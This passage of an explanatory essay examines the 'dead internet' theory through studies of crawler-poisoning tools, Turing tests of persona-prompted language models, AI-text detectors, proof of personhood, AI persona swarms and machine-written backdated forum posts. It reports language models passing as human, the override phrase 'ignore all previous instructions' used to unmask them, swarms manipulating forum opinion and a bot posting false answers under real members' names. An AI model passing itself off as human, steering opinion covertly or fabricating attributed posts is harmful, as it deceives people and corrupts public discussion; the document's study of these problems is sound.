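Filtering the web is harder than filtering a laboratory's own output. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined tools for feeding crawlers bad material. One tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in a maze of machine-made pages. A reconstruction of the filter behind FineWeb, a public training collection, let through 3% of the archived maze pages, and a search of 443 million FineWeb documents found one maze page. But a filter for computer code let through 93.6% of the code from another tool, although about two-thirds of the samples the researchers checked had defects. The filters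 were good at removing obvious rubbish but poor at spotting code that looked normal and didn't work.

*SynthSentry* (2026) argues that developers must now assume that any large web crawl is contaminated to an unknown degree. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends always keeping some human data, and suggests limiting synthetic text to 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning and 90% for low-risk creative work. These limits are rules of thumb. If the share of web pages with AI text rises from about a quarter to more than half, developers will have more filtering to do, but 50% is not a tipping point in the mathematics of model collapse.

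### Whether people can tell who is human

A person who can't recognise a bot has reason to distrust strangers even if bots are uncommon. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025, Jones and Bergen (2026) tested how well people can tell AI systems from humans. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The 284 participants were psychology students and people recruited online, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

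Some of the models were told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The others were told little more than to convince the interrogator that they were human. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, served as a comparison.

| AI system | Persona | Games in which the interrogator chose the AI as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
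| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Interrogators guessing at random would have chosen the AI as the human half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 with a persona more often than that, so it seemed more human to them than the actual humans did. The persona made a large difference, which suggests that a bot's success depends heavily on its operator's instructions. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it did best in an earlier trial, and a bot's operator would presumably choose one the same way.

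Most interrogators relied on small talk, which occurred in 61% of games. They were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did. Jones and Bergen also ran 15-minute games with the newer GPT-5, and report that a total of three systems reached at least 50% when suitably prompted.

Results from other settings are less bleak. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game called Human or Not, in which more than 1.5 million people chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the stranger was a bot. In Di Maio and colleagues' own test, 17 people and 19 language models talked in group chats of four, and the models sometimes passed as human. In spoken conversation,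 people judged correctly about 73% of the time (*Human or Machine?*, 2026).

Software can identify AI-generated text better than people can. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested various programs on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. The detector GPTZero identified the human in 89.4% of pairs, compared with 54.6% for the human judges. When the AI had a persona, the judges' accuracy fell to 39.9%, but GPTZero's hardly changed. GPTZero was much worse at recognising ELIZA, probably because ELIZA's output does not resemble a modern model's.

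That 89.4% also depends on having a human conversation to compare with the AI one. When GPTZero judged conversations one at a time, as a forum moderator would have to, its accuracy was 77.4%. The AI systems in the test were older than the best of the programs judging them, so a new model might be harder to detect.

This worry applies even when bots are a minority. Suppose 50 of a forum's 1,000 accounts are bots, and a member suspects 60% of the bots and 20% of the people. The member will suspect 30 bots and 190 people, so about six in seven of the suspicions will be wrong. The member will believe that more than a fifth of a 95% human forum is fake, and will still miss 20 bots. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones advised people to be "much less confident" that a stranger online is human.

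### Proving that someone is a person

One proposed remedy, known as proof of personhood, would let people prove that they are human without revealing who they are. Someone visits an issuer, such as a government office or a company, which puts a digital credential on their phone after checking that they are a real person and have not already received one. When they join a forum, the phone uses cryptography to show that it holds a valid credential without showing which one.

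The phone also creates a code that stays the same on that forum but is different on every other site. The forum can therefore stop one person from opening 1,000 accounts, but it can't use the code to find that person's account on a dating site. A spammer would need 1,000 people's credentials to run 1,000 accounts, which would make an attack like the one on Digg much more expensive.

The first privacy objection concerns the issuer, which has to recognise people who come back for a second credential and might use identity documents or biometric data to do so. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises, which they can't change as they would a stolen password. Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data there in March 2024.

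A badly designed credential system could also let the issuer and a website combine their records to identify an anonymous user, and a government could order them to do so. A dissident or a person with an embarrassing illness may have good reason to distrust a promise that this will never happen. People without documents or a suitable phone might be unable to get a credential. If most websites required one, refusing to get it would mean giving up much of the internet.

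Proof of personhood also can't show who wrote a post. Someone could prove they are human and then let a language model write all their posts, or rent their credential to a spammer. Proof of personhood would limit the number of accounts per person, which would help against large networks of bots, but it would do little about LinkedIn users who publish AI-written posts under their own names.

### Swarms of AI accounts

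The fear of coordinated AI accounts comes closest to the original theory. In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues published "How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy" in *Science*. They warned that one operator could soon direct many AI personas, each with its own history and memory. The personas could join a community, learn how its members talk, and adjust their messages based on the replies. Together, they could make a minority view look like a consensus.

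Identical posts exposed Floodify's accounts, but a language model can write a different message for each account. An operator can give a swarm of such accounts a goal, such as opposing a new housing development, and leave it to test which arguments work. One persona might complain about traffic, while another that has posted about gardening for months mentions the loss of trees.

A swarm could reverse the apparent majority in a community many times its size. Suppose a town's forum has 10,000 members, and 20 of them comment on the development, 15 in favour and five against. If 15 AI personas join the opponents, the thread now shows 20 against and 15 in favour, though the swarm makes up only about 0.15% of the forum's accounts. Readers who judge local opinion from the thread will get it wrong, even if none of the arguments persuades them.

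Some evidence supports parts of this forecast. The AI comments in the Zurich experiment changed people's minds, but they were not coordinated, and people on that forum had asked for opposing arguments. The political accounts Anthropic found were coordinated, but none of their posts went viral. Neither case shows a swarm changing a country's politics.

Schroeder and colleagues warn about what the technology makes possible but do not count existing swarms, and the effects may be smaller than they fear for several reasons. People get political information from friends, television and parties as well as strangers' comments. The study of Russian accounts in 2016 found no meaningful relationship between seeing their posts and changing one's vote. A political campaign might hesitate to let software control its message, since it could lose more votes if the swarm were exposed than the swarm had won.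 Rival swarms might also partly cancel each other out.

But those older results may not apply to accounts that can hold a conversation for months. The lack of a known large swarm is also weak evidence that none exists, because a good one would look like a group of ordinary people. A better test would be to compare opinion in similar communities with and without a swarm, but researchers can't ethically expose people to one without their consent.

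A swarm of this kind is useful only on a mostly human internet. Bergen told UC San Diego that many people would like to use bots to win votes, sell products or obtain social security numbers. Bots can't vote, so running a swarm that talked mainly to other bots would waste money.

### The backdated posts on PhysicsForums

PhysicsForums, a website for science discussion and homework help, has kept its old posts online since 2003. In 2025 an article on Hall of Dreams reported that somebody had added machine-written answers to old discussions and attributed them to members, many of whom had left years before.

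One of those members, ravenprp, appeared to have written 2,891 posts, most of them within seven months in 2006 and 2007. In these posts, the author claimed expertise in everything from fasteners to medical physics, and in one dated 2007 claimed to be a language model from OpenAI, a company founded in 2015. A copy of ravenprp's profile saved by the Wayback Machine in 2019 listed only 74 posts. The real ravenprp had been an engineering student who asked for advice about textbooks.

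The article's two writers then looked for similar posts across the site. PhysicsForums numbers its posts in order, so a post with a higher number should have a later date. If post 5,000,000 comes from 2015, for example, post 6,800,000 can't come from 2007. The writers sampled 30,000 posts and looked for dates that were too early for their numbers. They excluded about 150,000 posts that the site had legitimately imported from another forum in 2022, as well as small differences that ordinary editing could explain.

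The writers estimated that somebody had inserted about 115,000 machine-written posts between March 2023 and February 2024, under the names of at least 110 members. They could tell from the numbering only that a post had arrived late, so they had to judge from the text that a machine had written it. Greg Bernhardt, the site's founder, partly confirmed their account. He told them that the backdated answers came from "test accounts" and were part of a failed internal test of a bot for old, unanswered questions. The writers found this hard to reconcile with the number of real members' names involved.

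The harm to those members doesn't depend on how many posts there were. Someone who searches for a former member's name may find false statements about physics that the member never made. Members who have stopped visiting are unlikely to find out, and readers can't easily ask them. One active member noticed that an account had posted in 2022 although its owner had last logged in ten years earlier, but the others blamed a database fault.

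The inserted posts made up only 1.6% of the site's posts and 3% of its words. The writers estimated that people had written just 66% of the words when AI-written summaries and question-and-answer lists added to old pages by the site were also counted. Bernhardt later removed the lists. PhysicsForums was therefore still mostly written by people, but the dates it displayed were no longer reliable.

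Those dates matter because researchers use text from before ChatGPT to measure detectors' false positive rates. Suppose a detector flags 1% of human posts and 95% of machine-written ones, and a team tests it on 1,000 old posts from such a site. If 16 of those posts are machine-written and backdated, the detector will flag about 15 of them and about 10 human posts, so the team will calculate a false positive rate of 2.5% instead of 1%. When the team uses that rate to correct its results for another website, where machines wrote 5% of the posts, it will estimate that they wrote only about 3.5%.

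A copy saved at the time, such as the Common Crawl snapshots that Visokay and colleagues used, avoids this problem because a website's owner can't rewrite it later. Developers who want human text to protect their models from collapse can also use old snapshots. But no snapshot includes everything. If nobody saved a discussion before fake answers were added, a future reader may have only the altered version and no way to tell which answers are original.

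Backdated posts could also create false evidence for the Dead Internet Theory. A believer who found ravenprp's post about being a language model could present it as proof that secret AI was already posting on forums in 2007. The saved profile from 2019 shows that the post probably did not exist yet.

### What the name does to the discussion

Before the theory had a name, people uneasy about repetitive posts, fake pictures and strangers who might be bots had to describe each separately. "The dead internet" covers them all. Having one name helps people find others with the same suspicion, and probably explains why the phrase has spread from imageboards to medical journals. It also encourages people to treat separate problems as one. Blocking crawlers won't stop an AI swarm, for example, nor will proof of personhood keep a website's owner from backdating posts.

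Using the theory's name for worries about LLM-generated content also links them to the original conspiracy theory. New Humanist included the theory in a 2025 guide to conspiracy theories, alongside claims that 5G phone masts spread illness and that Joe Biden is a robot. Mike Rothschild, who writes about conspiracy theories, told the magazine that the theory mixes "conspiracism and the actual shifting reality of the internet". Readers who know only the conspiracy may dismiss well-founded complaints about fake accounts, while others may start to take the conspiracy seriously because they have seen such accounts.

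Academic writers can pass on the same mixture, as Muzumdar and colleagues do when they repeat the accusations against governments and corporations. They also use the word "dead" inconsistently, describing the internet as "lifeless in its human essence" but concluding that human activity "remains a driving force".

Calling the internet "dead" implies that the change has already happened and can't be undone. People who accept the word tend to ask when the internet died and who killed it, as the forum posters did. They have less reason to ask how quickly machine-made text is spreading, or whether a platform could slow it by changing what it recommends. If the internet were dead, there would also be little point in keeping dated copies of human writing, a job that gets harder as people rewrite or delete old pages.
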